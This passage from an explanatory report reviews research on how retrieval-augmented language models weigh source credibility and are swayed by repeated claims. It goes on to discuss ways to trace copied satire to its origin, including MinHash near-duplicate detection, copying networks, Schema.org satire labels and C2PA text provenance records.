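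All 13 models favoured a table with any kind of source over one marked as having none. Government sources ranked first overall, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers also had an advantage. Most models slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject, which is sensible for ordinary news but unhelpful when a Cwmbran paper publishes a prank about Cwmbran.

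The newspapers in this experiment were invented, so their names alone gave them an advantage over a person, without any record of accurate reporting. PolitiFact traced sites with similar names, such as "Dos Palos News" and "Ohio Press Pro", to one likely owner. A story copied to such a site might gain credibility from the site's name even if the model had no information about the site.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models favored the same source as when they chose between facts, but more strongly. In 38, they favored the other source. Credibility ratings like those Yang and Menczer collected are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what a model will do with a retrieved page.

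Nothing in the prompt showed which table was right, so a cautious model should have declined to choose. The researchers added the option "Can't be answered", but when no sources were named, seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 5%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%, at 59%, and naming the sources lowered that figure to 46%.

### The repetition effect

A second unreliable person who independently reports the same thing adds some evidence, but the same person repeating it does not. To separate these two cases, Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users, the strongest and weakest kinds of source in the ranking. They presented the users' claim in three ways and measured how far each moved the models from their original preference.

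| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

With two tables from different users, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. They also switched when both tables came from the same user, although the second table added no evidence. When a single table named both users, the models generally stayed with the government source.

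The size of the shift depended almost entirely on how often the text appeared. Adding a second user to a repeated table increased the shift by only about four points, from 30.0 to 33.9. A model that counted distinct users would have responded the same way to both arrangements with two users, and would not have been affected by a user merely repeating the claim.

Repeating a table with no source could also reverse the models' preference for a table with a source. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source, so source names provide some protection. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before.

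The researchers told the models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility, and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect somewhat, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking of sources.

### Training a model to disregard repetition

Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. They used two versions of the model. The "teacher" stayed fixed, while the "student" could change. The student received a prompt *U*, in which each table appeared once, and a prompt *R*, which repeated one of them at random. Training reduced this quantity:

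loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher on *U*, student on *U*) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher on *U*, student on *R*)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives the two answers probabilities *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the student *s*₁ and *s*₂, then:

*D* = *t*₁ ln(*t*₁/*s*₁) + *t*₂ ln(*t*₂/*s*₂)

Suppose the teacher assigns the government's answer a probability of 70% when nothing is repeated. If the student assigns it 40% after repetition, *D* is about 0.18, compared with about 0.001 if the student assigns it 68%. The second part of the loss therefore trains the student to answer the repeated prompt as the teacher answered the plain one. The first part keeps the student's answers to plain prompts from drifting, and the researchers finished with 200 training steps on that part alone.

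The training data covered 12 fictional subjects and used only newspapers and people as sources. The test covered the other 361 subjects and used government bodies and social media users as sources, so the student couldn't succeed by memorising particular facts or source names. The researchers combined the training with an instruction to consider source credibility.

| Source opposing the government | Preference for government without repetition | Shift caused by repeating the opposing claim |
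|---|---|---|
| None given | 29.6 before, 21.5 after | 45.9 before, 9.6 after |
| Social media user | 3.4 before, 9.1 after | 33.2 before, 7.2 after |

Training reduced the repetition effect by 79% when the repeated claim had no source and by 78% when it came from social media users. Subtracting the shift caused by repetition from the preference for the government source gives a rough estimate of the net preference. Before training, a repeated social media claim was preferred over the government source by about 30 points. After training, the government source was preferred by about two points, a margin small enough that a third or fourth copy of the claim might reverse it. Against repeated claims with no source, the government source went from about 16 points behind to about 12 ahead.

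"Before" means the original model with its original prompt, so the figures don't separate the effect of the training from that of the instruction. The researchers trained only one small model, and nobody has shown that a large commercial model would respond the same way.

The experiment differs from a search in several other ways. The models only chose between two letters, without reasoning in steps or writing an answer. A model able to write could point out that two passages are identical. The researchers used tables to exclude the influence of writing style, but this also excluded tone and absurdity. Because every detail was invented and equally plausible, the models had no knowledge to use against a false claim.

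Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate would have solved the problem in their experiment. Real copies vary in wording and in what they leave out, so a system can't always find them by looking for identical text. It is unknown whether a loosely rewritten copy has as much influence as an exact one.

### Adding descriptions of the sources

A search system can look up a site and tell the model what it finds, instead of relying on what the model has learned about the site. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested where this information helps most. They built a collection called CONFACT from claims that professional fact-checkers had settled.

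One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The researchers turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and saved the first ten pages that Google returned. The pages for the Pogba question included opposite answers from the BBC and the Mehr News Agency, which MBFC considers unreliable. GPT-4 found 611 questions on which the pages conflicted, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287.

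Ge and colleagues took descriptions of the sites from MBFC and used them at three stages. They removed pages from unreliable sites before ranking, or raised the rank of passages from reliable sites, or left the ranking alone and put a description of the site next to each passage that the model read. For the second method, they calculated each passage's rank as follows:

score = relevance + β × credibility

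A larger β gives the site's reputation more influence. The table shows how often three models answered the 611 questions correctly when they had to reply without step-by-step reasoning.

| Use of the site ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Removing unreliable sites | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Changing the ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
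| Description next to each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Placing descriptions next to the passages worked best for all three models, but the gains were only about one to two percentage points. Changing the ranking made every model perform worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a reliable site may not have the passage that settles the question, so favouring it can push out better evidence. Removing unreliable pages can also remove the false claim that the model needs to refute. Both methods also reduce a written description to a level or a number. This would be a serious loss for satire, since "a satirical newspaper" gives a model much more information than a low score does.

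Accuracy makes the methods here look better than they are because the correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 79.5% of the time, more often than almost every method in the table. Ge and colleagues therefore also report the macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", giving them equal weight. Always answering "no" would score only about 44% on this measure.

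Mistral did best on these questions when accuracy and macro-F1 are considered together, scoring 80.0% and 73.5%. It had descriptions from MBFC, or ones that a language model had compiled from web searches when MBFC had none. Without any descriptions, it scored 77.6% and 70.8%.

Ge and colleagues recommend combining the descriptions with step-by-step reasoning or an explicit instruction to discount unreliable sources. The support for step-by-step reasoning is mixed. On the 611 questions, adding MBFC's descriptions to it changed the macro-F1 by −0.2 points for Llama 3.1, +0.1 for Qwen-2 and +2.4 for Mistral. The gains were larger on the 287 questions with human-confirmed conflicts, at 0.6, 3.4 and 4.5 points. (The paper's text mentions a ten-point F1 gain for Llama 3.1 on the larger set, but the biggest like-for-like gain in its table is about three points.)

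The researchers also gave ten of the questions each to four people who work on language technology. Their accuracy was 49.5% without descriptions, 50.3% with MBFC's, and 48.5% with the automatic ones added. This sample is too small to establish such small differences, though the scores suggest that the questions were hard.

### Jokes on trusted sites and jokes with many copies

None of these experiments used reposted satire, so applying their results to it is an inference. A site's reputation describes where a page is hosted, and a copied joke is hosted on a site that didn't write it. Telling a model that *The Onion* is satirical should help with the original rocks story, but an accurate description of ResFrac would probably make the copy more convincing.

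Better reputation data could therefore make some answers worse. A system that learns to trust a news agency such as UPI over anonymous websites will usually benefit, but in the case of the roundabout record, UPI's reputation would make an April Fools' joke seem more credible. A satirist's low rating could also lead to errors if it caused a system to drop the original page, which is labelled as satire, and keep an unlabelled copy from a more reputable site.

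Repetition could also mislead a model. The experiment suggests that if a search system gives a model three pages that repeat the claim about Cwmbran's record, the repetition could influence the answer even if the model also has a page from a better source. Removing exact duplicates would help with pages like ArcaMax's, which reprinted UPI's text, but could leave a rewritten version in place.

The shift was much smaller for a single table with two names, which suggests a way to reduce the effect of repetition. If a system can establish that several stories are copies, it could merge them into one entry that lists every site carrying the story. The entry would show the model how widely the story had spread without repeating the claim.

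Even a model that weighed site reputation perfectly would have had few serious sources to choose from when someone asked how many rocks to eat. Schuster and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues, gave their models sources that disagreed. In a data void, there may be no serious page to prefer, so the model can only repeat the joke or decline to answer. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested hardly ever declined.

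## Tracing a copied text back to its origin

ResFrac's reputation doesn't help a search system judge a story on its site that *The Onion* wrote. The story's original source would be more useful, as would the fact that UPI's roundabout story came from Cwmbran Life on 1 April. To use this information, the system has to detect that several pages share a text, work out which page came first, identify that page's genre and apply it to the copies. Search companies already look for duplicates to remove, and they could use the same matches to connect a copy with its original.

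### Finding near-identical pages

A test for identical pages fails as soon as somebody changes a comma. Near-duplicate detection instead compares overlapping sequences of words, known as shingles. The headline from the invented *Weekly Turnip*, "Dentists Urge Public to Give Teeth One Day Off a Week", has nine three-word shingles, beginning with "dentists urge public", "urge public to" and "public to give". The Jaccard similarity of texts *A* and *B* is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

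*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If a copier changes "public" to "people", three of the nine shingles change. The two headlines then share six shingles out of twelve, so their similarity is 0.5.

Changing a single word lowers the similarity score much less in a long text. A 500-word article has 496 five-word shingles, and changing one word alters at most five of them. Ten widely spaced changes leave 446 shared shingles out of 546 in the two versions combined, a similarity of 0.82. After 42 such changes the similarity is about 0.4, although the copy still has over 90% of the original's words.

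Copying only part of a text also lowers the score. An exact copy of 100 consecutive words from that article has a similarity of only 0.19. Containment, a related measure, divides the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter text, so it equals 1 here. It is therefore better for matching a retrieved passage with a complete article.

A million pages form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, reduces each page to a short list of numbers. A hash function turns every shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle, and the system keeps the smallest number for each page. Among all the distinct shingles on two pages, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two pages have the same minimum when that shingle occurs on both, so the probability of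 a match equals their Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, each page gets 100 minimums, and the share that match between two pages is an estimate of their similarity.

Banding avoids comparing even these short lists for every pair. The system divides the 100 numbers into 20 bands of five rows and compares two pages only if all five numbers agree in at least one band. One band agrees with probability *s*⁵, so all 20 disagree with probability (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰, and:

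probability of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰

For a copy with a similarity of 0.8, *s*⁵ is about 0.33, and the system finds the pair about 99.96% of the time. For a rewrite with a similarity of 0.4, *s*⁵ is about 0.01, and it finds the pair about 19% of the time. Using more bands with fewer rows catches more rewrites but also more pages that have little in common:

| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 rows | 50 bands of 2 rows |
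|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 99.98% |
| 0.6 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | Almost 100% |

A match only selects a pair for a full comparison, so the extra matches don't necessarily produce wrong labels. They do take computing time, which adds up across billions of pages.

UPI's rewrite of the roundabout story probably has a similarity to the original well below 0.4. Rare details would be a better guide to its origin, because few unrelated pages would contain the averages 2.75 and 1.46 together with a quotation from Brian Dougal. But two reporters at the same real event may also quote the same person and figures, so a system that treated every shared detail as copying would discard real corroboration.

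### Deciding which page came first

A system that treats the earliest page as the original may not know which page came first. A crawler records when it first saw each page, and it usually visits large, busy sites more often than small ones. UPI published its version on the same day as Cwmbran Life, so a crawler could easily have found UPI's version first.

The publisher sets the date shown on a page. Moving a site to new software can reset its dates, and a dishonest copier can enter any date. Archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated snapshots that the publisher doesn't control. A snapshot shows that a page existed by a certain day, but the page may be much older. Archives also miss many pages on small sites.

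Some satire gets its label only after publication. Ben Black labelled the roundabout story on the afternoon he published it, and *Esquire* added its note after about ninety minutes. Any crawler or person that copied either story before then got a version without a label. A system should therefore use the earliest version of a page for dating and check later versions for a label. Later versions can also mislead, as when Thomas Germain added a false statement that his hot-dog ranking wasn't satire.

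If the origin page disappears, the oldest surviving copy looks like the original. Z League deleted its Glorbo article, which survives only because somebody archived it. Without an archive, an AI system might treat an unlabelled copy as a sincere article by whoever hosts it.

Credits can show the order in which a text was copied, even without dates. ArcaMax credited UPI, and UPI credited Cwmbran Life, whose page now opens by saying the story was an April Fools' joke. Following those credits would have identified the prank, which shingles alone might have missed. But AJUAnews left out the credit to Christopher Blair, and a credit may lead only partway to the origin. *American Heritage* took Mencken's bathtub hoax from the *Gilcrease Gazette*, which hadn't invented it.

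Website owners can also identify the original in a page's code with a canonical link, which gives the address that search engines should treat as the main version. A blog post, *Domains, power, the commons, credit, SEO, and some code implications* (2019), recommends that people who repost an article use this link to credit the original. One person involved with such a repost replied with thanks for "opening my eyes" and promised to correct the site the next day. This single anecdote suggests that even well-meaning reposters may not know about the link. Publishing software often fills in the page's own address automatically, so it can mark a copy as the original without anyone meaning to deceive.

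Scholars trace the history of medieval manuscripts by looking for errors and omissions that copies share, and the same method works for reposted articles. ArcaMax's version lacks the rap verse that UPI dropped, so it probably came through UPI, as the credit also indicates. The fullest version is often the oldest, but a copier can add material, so completeness is also only a clue. A careful system would combine all these signals and record a confidence level for the result.

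### Attaching the genre to the copies

Once the system has found a passage's origin, it can add a note to each copy, such as "This passage first appeared in *The Onion*, a satirical publication, in 2021." The note should describe only the passage. Germain's BBC article repeats his invented ranking to explain that it is false, so labeling the whole article satire would be wrong.

A mistaken origin would affect the labeling of copies as efficiently as a correct one. Someone could paste a true report onto a satirical site and give it an earlier date. If the system relied on that date, it would mark every genuine copy of the report as satire. An uncertain match should therefore prompt a search for independent evidence, and only a well-supported match should discredit a claim.

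### Judging sites by whose articles they copy

Copying can also help predict whether a news site is reliable. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) makes this prediction from the sites a news site exchanged articles with. Its data came from *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adali, 2019), a collection of 713,534 English-language articles from 194 outlets. A program gathered the articles from the outlets' news feeds twice a day between February and November 2018.

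Gruppi and colleagues represented each article as a list of word weights. A word gets a high weight if it occurs often in that article but in few others. For two lists *a* and *b*, they calculated the cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means the articles use words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no weighted words in common. The researchers counted the later of two articles from different outlets as a copy if they appeared within five days of each other and scored at least 0.85. They drew a network with an arrow from each outlet to those that copied it. An outlet that published 1,000 articles, 100 of them copied from Reuters, would receive an arrow from Reuters with a weight of 0.1.

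A program called Node2Vec took random walks along these arrows and gave each outlet a list of 40 numbers, so that outlets in similar parts of the network got similar lists. The researchers had labels for 52 outlets, 25 reliable and 27 unreliable, based on ratings from NewsGuard and a list called OpenSources. They trained a classifier on about 80% of the outlets, tested it on articles from the rest, and repeated this 50 times, splitting the outlets differently each time.

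| Information given to the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word vectors from the article | 63.6% |
| Features of style, emotion and bias | 68.9% |
| Position in the copying network | 80.2% |
| Word vectors and position in the network | 83.6% |

The labelled training data did not include the test outlets, so this tested reliability predictions on held-out publishers. The network classifier was also right on many articles that the other classifiers got wrong, including 83% of those misclassified by the one based on style, emotion and bias. But each round tested only about ten outlets, and every article from an outlet had the same position in the network, so the thousands of test articles provided only about ten separate tests of the network's value per round.

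The network classifier often misclassified Reuters and *The Guardian*. British outlets copied heavily from both, but the researchers had no labels for those outlets, so the classifier had little evidence about that part of the network. Adding information about the text corrected these errors.

Copying habits also changed more slowly than subjects in the news. A classifier that learned word vectors from the first month's articles fell from 61% to 50% accuracy over the ten months. One that also used a version of the network built from that first month fell from 75% to 70%.

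Gruppi and colleagues didn't test satire. The method would probably have identified AJUAnews quickly, because nearly all its articles came from Blair's network. ResFrac's single *Onion* story would have provided almost no information. Cwmbran Life might not have been in the network of news sites, since Nørregaard and colleagues left out small local ones. A five-day window also misses reposts of old jokes.

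The researchers suggested that the network might separate finer categories of outlet, and they left partial copying to later work. No published study seems to have used the network to find satire, although NewsGuard and OpenSources both have a satire category that could have supplied the labels. Gruppi and colleagues argued that copying patterns are expensive to disguise because an unreliable outlet would have to write its own stories. This advantage has probably weakened since 2021, because a language model can now reword a story cheaply, perhaps enough to bring it below the 0.85 threshold.

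### A satire label in the page's code

A system wouldn't have to infer an origin page's genre if the publisher had declared it. Dan Brickley coordinates Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines. In April 2012 a friend of his shared a false story in which Mitt Romney claimed to relate to black people because his ancestors had owned slaves. The friend had checked it briefly and thought it looked real. The site had a disclaimer on another page, but the story's code described it as an ordinary "Article". Brickley proposed a new type, SatiricalArticle.

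Brickley (2012) doubted that labeling satire would catch on, because satirical sites presumably got much of their traffic from people sharing shocking "news" and a label could slow that down. He also suggested that third parties might supply the labels, which would help with publishers like Blair who want some readers to believe the story.

Schema.org adopted the *SatiricalArticle* type, drawing on work by the Trust Project, a journalism initiative. Its entry defines the type as an article that is mainly satirical, "i.e. unlikely to be literally true". The entry adds that people sometimes satirise scholarly articles, so the type would have suited the bixonimania papers. Schema.org's guide *Markup for News* lists the type as "pending", which means it awaits wider review and feedback from users.

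The label is in the page's code, so someone who copies only the visible text doesn't copy the label, and the new site's software may describe the copy as an "Article" or "NewsArticle". A scraper that takes all the code could preserve the label, unless the scraper's owner deletes it. Like other metadata, the label must also reach the model to be useful.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many satirists use Schema.org's SatiricalArticle type. In June 2026 Google and Schema.org released counts of how many websites use each term (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*, 2026). A site counts once no matter how many of its pages use a term (*About Usage Statistics*). PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reports that 485 of the 958 types appear on fewer than 1,000 sites each, while NewsArticle appears on between 100,000 and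 a million. It gives no figure for SatiricalArticle. A low count wouldn't prove that satirists ignore the type, because there may not be many satirical sites. *About Usage Statistics* makes the same point about medical and government terms.

Publishers that mix comedy and journalism can also label individual items as satire. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, has had a machine-readable genre code for satire since 2020, defined in its *Satire* (2020). Schema.org lets publishers attach such codes to many kinds of work, including broadcasts, so Radio France could use one to mark a single comedy item.

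Schema.org has a separate satire rating, *SatireOrParodyContent*, for fact-checkers who review images, video and audio. Fact-checkers are meant to consider how the item was published or shared, so a later repost without the original context is more likely to be rated "missing context". The same picture can therefore receive two ratings, much as Lead Stories may call an original story satire and a copy false. An AI system would need both ratings, because "missing context" alone doesn't show that the original was a joke.

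### Signed records that travel with text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording statements about a file's history, such as how it was created and edited (C2PA, 2026, version 2.3). The software that makes the record signs it with a secret key, so anyone can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the content, ties the record to that content. If someone edits the file with compatible software, the new record can refer to the old one and so preserve part of the reposting chain.

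The standard is designed to record a file's origin, not to judge whether its content is true. The statements it defines include ones for edits, ingredients and time stamps, but none specifically for genre, though publishers can add their own. A valid signature from *The Onion* would still give a system most of the information it needs, because the system could look up what *The Onion* is. A signature from an obscure satirist would be less informative without a genre statement. C2PA (2025) also acknowledges in a white paper that records can have gaps, for example when someone modifies a file without updating its record.

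C2PA's first examples were photographs, whose files have room for hidden data, but pasted text has no file to hold the record. The method for plain text therefore encodes the record in invisible characters after the last visible word. Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, has 256 suitable ones, one for each possible byte. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library, this method lets a record survive copying and pasting, and the specification reserves it for cases where no other method is feasible.

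How well the record survives depends on what the copier does:

- If somebody pastes the whole text into a site that keeps invisible characters, the record goes with it and still matches the words.
- If somebody changes a visible word, the hash no longer matches, although a system could still find the old record.
- If somebody copies only the opening paragraphs, or pastes the text into software that removes invisible characters, the record is gone.

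Splitting an article into passages causes a similar loss inside a search system, because the record is at the very end and only the last passage contains it. To prevent this, an engineer would have to read the record before splitting the text and then attach the result to every passage.

Web pages can instead put the record, or a link to it, in the page's header code. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports this method, the invisible characters and a third method for structured files such as program code. Using the header avoids adding thousands of invisible characters to the article, but someone who copies only the article's text will lose the record or link, just as they would lose a SatiricalArticle label.

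Publishers can also store records in an external database, which C2PA suggests for formats that can't hold a record. A system could then search the database using a fingerprint, a set of features that stays similar when the content changes slightly. For text, MinHash values could serve as the fingerprint. Near-duplicate detection would find the record, and the signature would establish who had published the text. The signed time stamp would help establish which version came first, provided that the real author signed before any copier did.

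In 2026, developers can get free software for all three text methods. Encypher offers versions in four programming languages and sells related services, so it has a commercial interest in the standard. Satirists may not use these tools even though they are free, and there seems to be no published count of web articles with such records.

### Whether a label spoils the joke

Satirists have a reason to resist labels even when they don't want to deceive anyone. In 2016 Anthony Novak parodied the police department of Parma, Ohio, on a Facebook page he created. The police arrested him, a jury acquitted him, and he sued. After a federal appeals court ruled against him in *Novak v. City of Parma*, he asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and in October 2022 *The Onion* filed a brief supporting him.

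In its brief in Novak's case, *The Onion* argued that parody has to fool people for a moment to work. Readers first take the imitation seriously, then notice that something is wrong and laugh partly at their own mistake. *The Onion* said a warning at the top would prevent this, and that reasonable readers don't need one. It also mentioned that a Chinese state news outlet had republished its story naming Kim Jong Un the sexiest man alive. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

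Putting the label in a page's code largely resolves the artistic objection, because readers don't see it. *The Onion* could mark every article as a SatiricalArticle without changing the visible pages. A search engine could still weaken the joke by displaying the label beside the headline, where people would see it before they clicked. The label would spoil less in an AI answer, because a model that turns the rocks story into dietary advice has already removed the reader's chance to discover the joke.

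The brief was about punishing a parodist who hadn't announced the joke, not about voluntary metadata. Invisible labels also have practical limits. Novak published on Facebook, where users can't add their own Schema.org code. And if Brickley was right about traffic, some publishers will omit the label even though readers wouldn't notice it.

### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether giving a retrieval system's model the copying history of a text helps it recognise the genre. Two studies from 2026 examined related information about sources.

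Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assigned each type of source a reliability weight and multiplied it by the document's similarity to the question:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

Here *q* is the question, *d* is the document and λ(*s*) is the weight for the document's source type. In a collection of 120 health documents, the share of suitable documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The test assumed that metadata would identify the unreliable sources, but metadata can't identify a joke copied to a reputable site.

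*Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes checking retrieved pages before the system writes an answer. It focuses mainly on commercial and political interests, such as a product review by someone who earns money from sales. For each question and page, the system can use the page, add context, exclude it or send it for review, without permanently labelling the publisher. That would suit ResFrac, whose page about rocks needs a note while its pages about hydraulic fracturing don't. The study audits 200 real web addresses but doesn't test how the checks change a model's answers.

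A direct test could use recent, obscure satire and strange true stories, the same material as a fair held-out publisher test. Researchers would place exact copies and sober rewrites of both on ordinary websites. The model would answer questions from the same passage while seeing either the host's name alone, a list of earlier copies with their dates, or that list with the origin's genre added. If only the last condition helped, the model would be benefiting from the genre label and not from the history. The true stories would show whether the extra information also made the model reject real news. Some histories should name the wrong origin, because a working system would sometimes make that mistake too.
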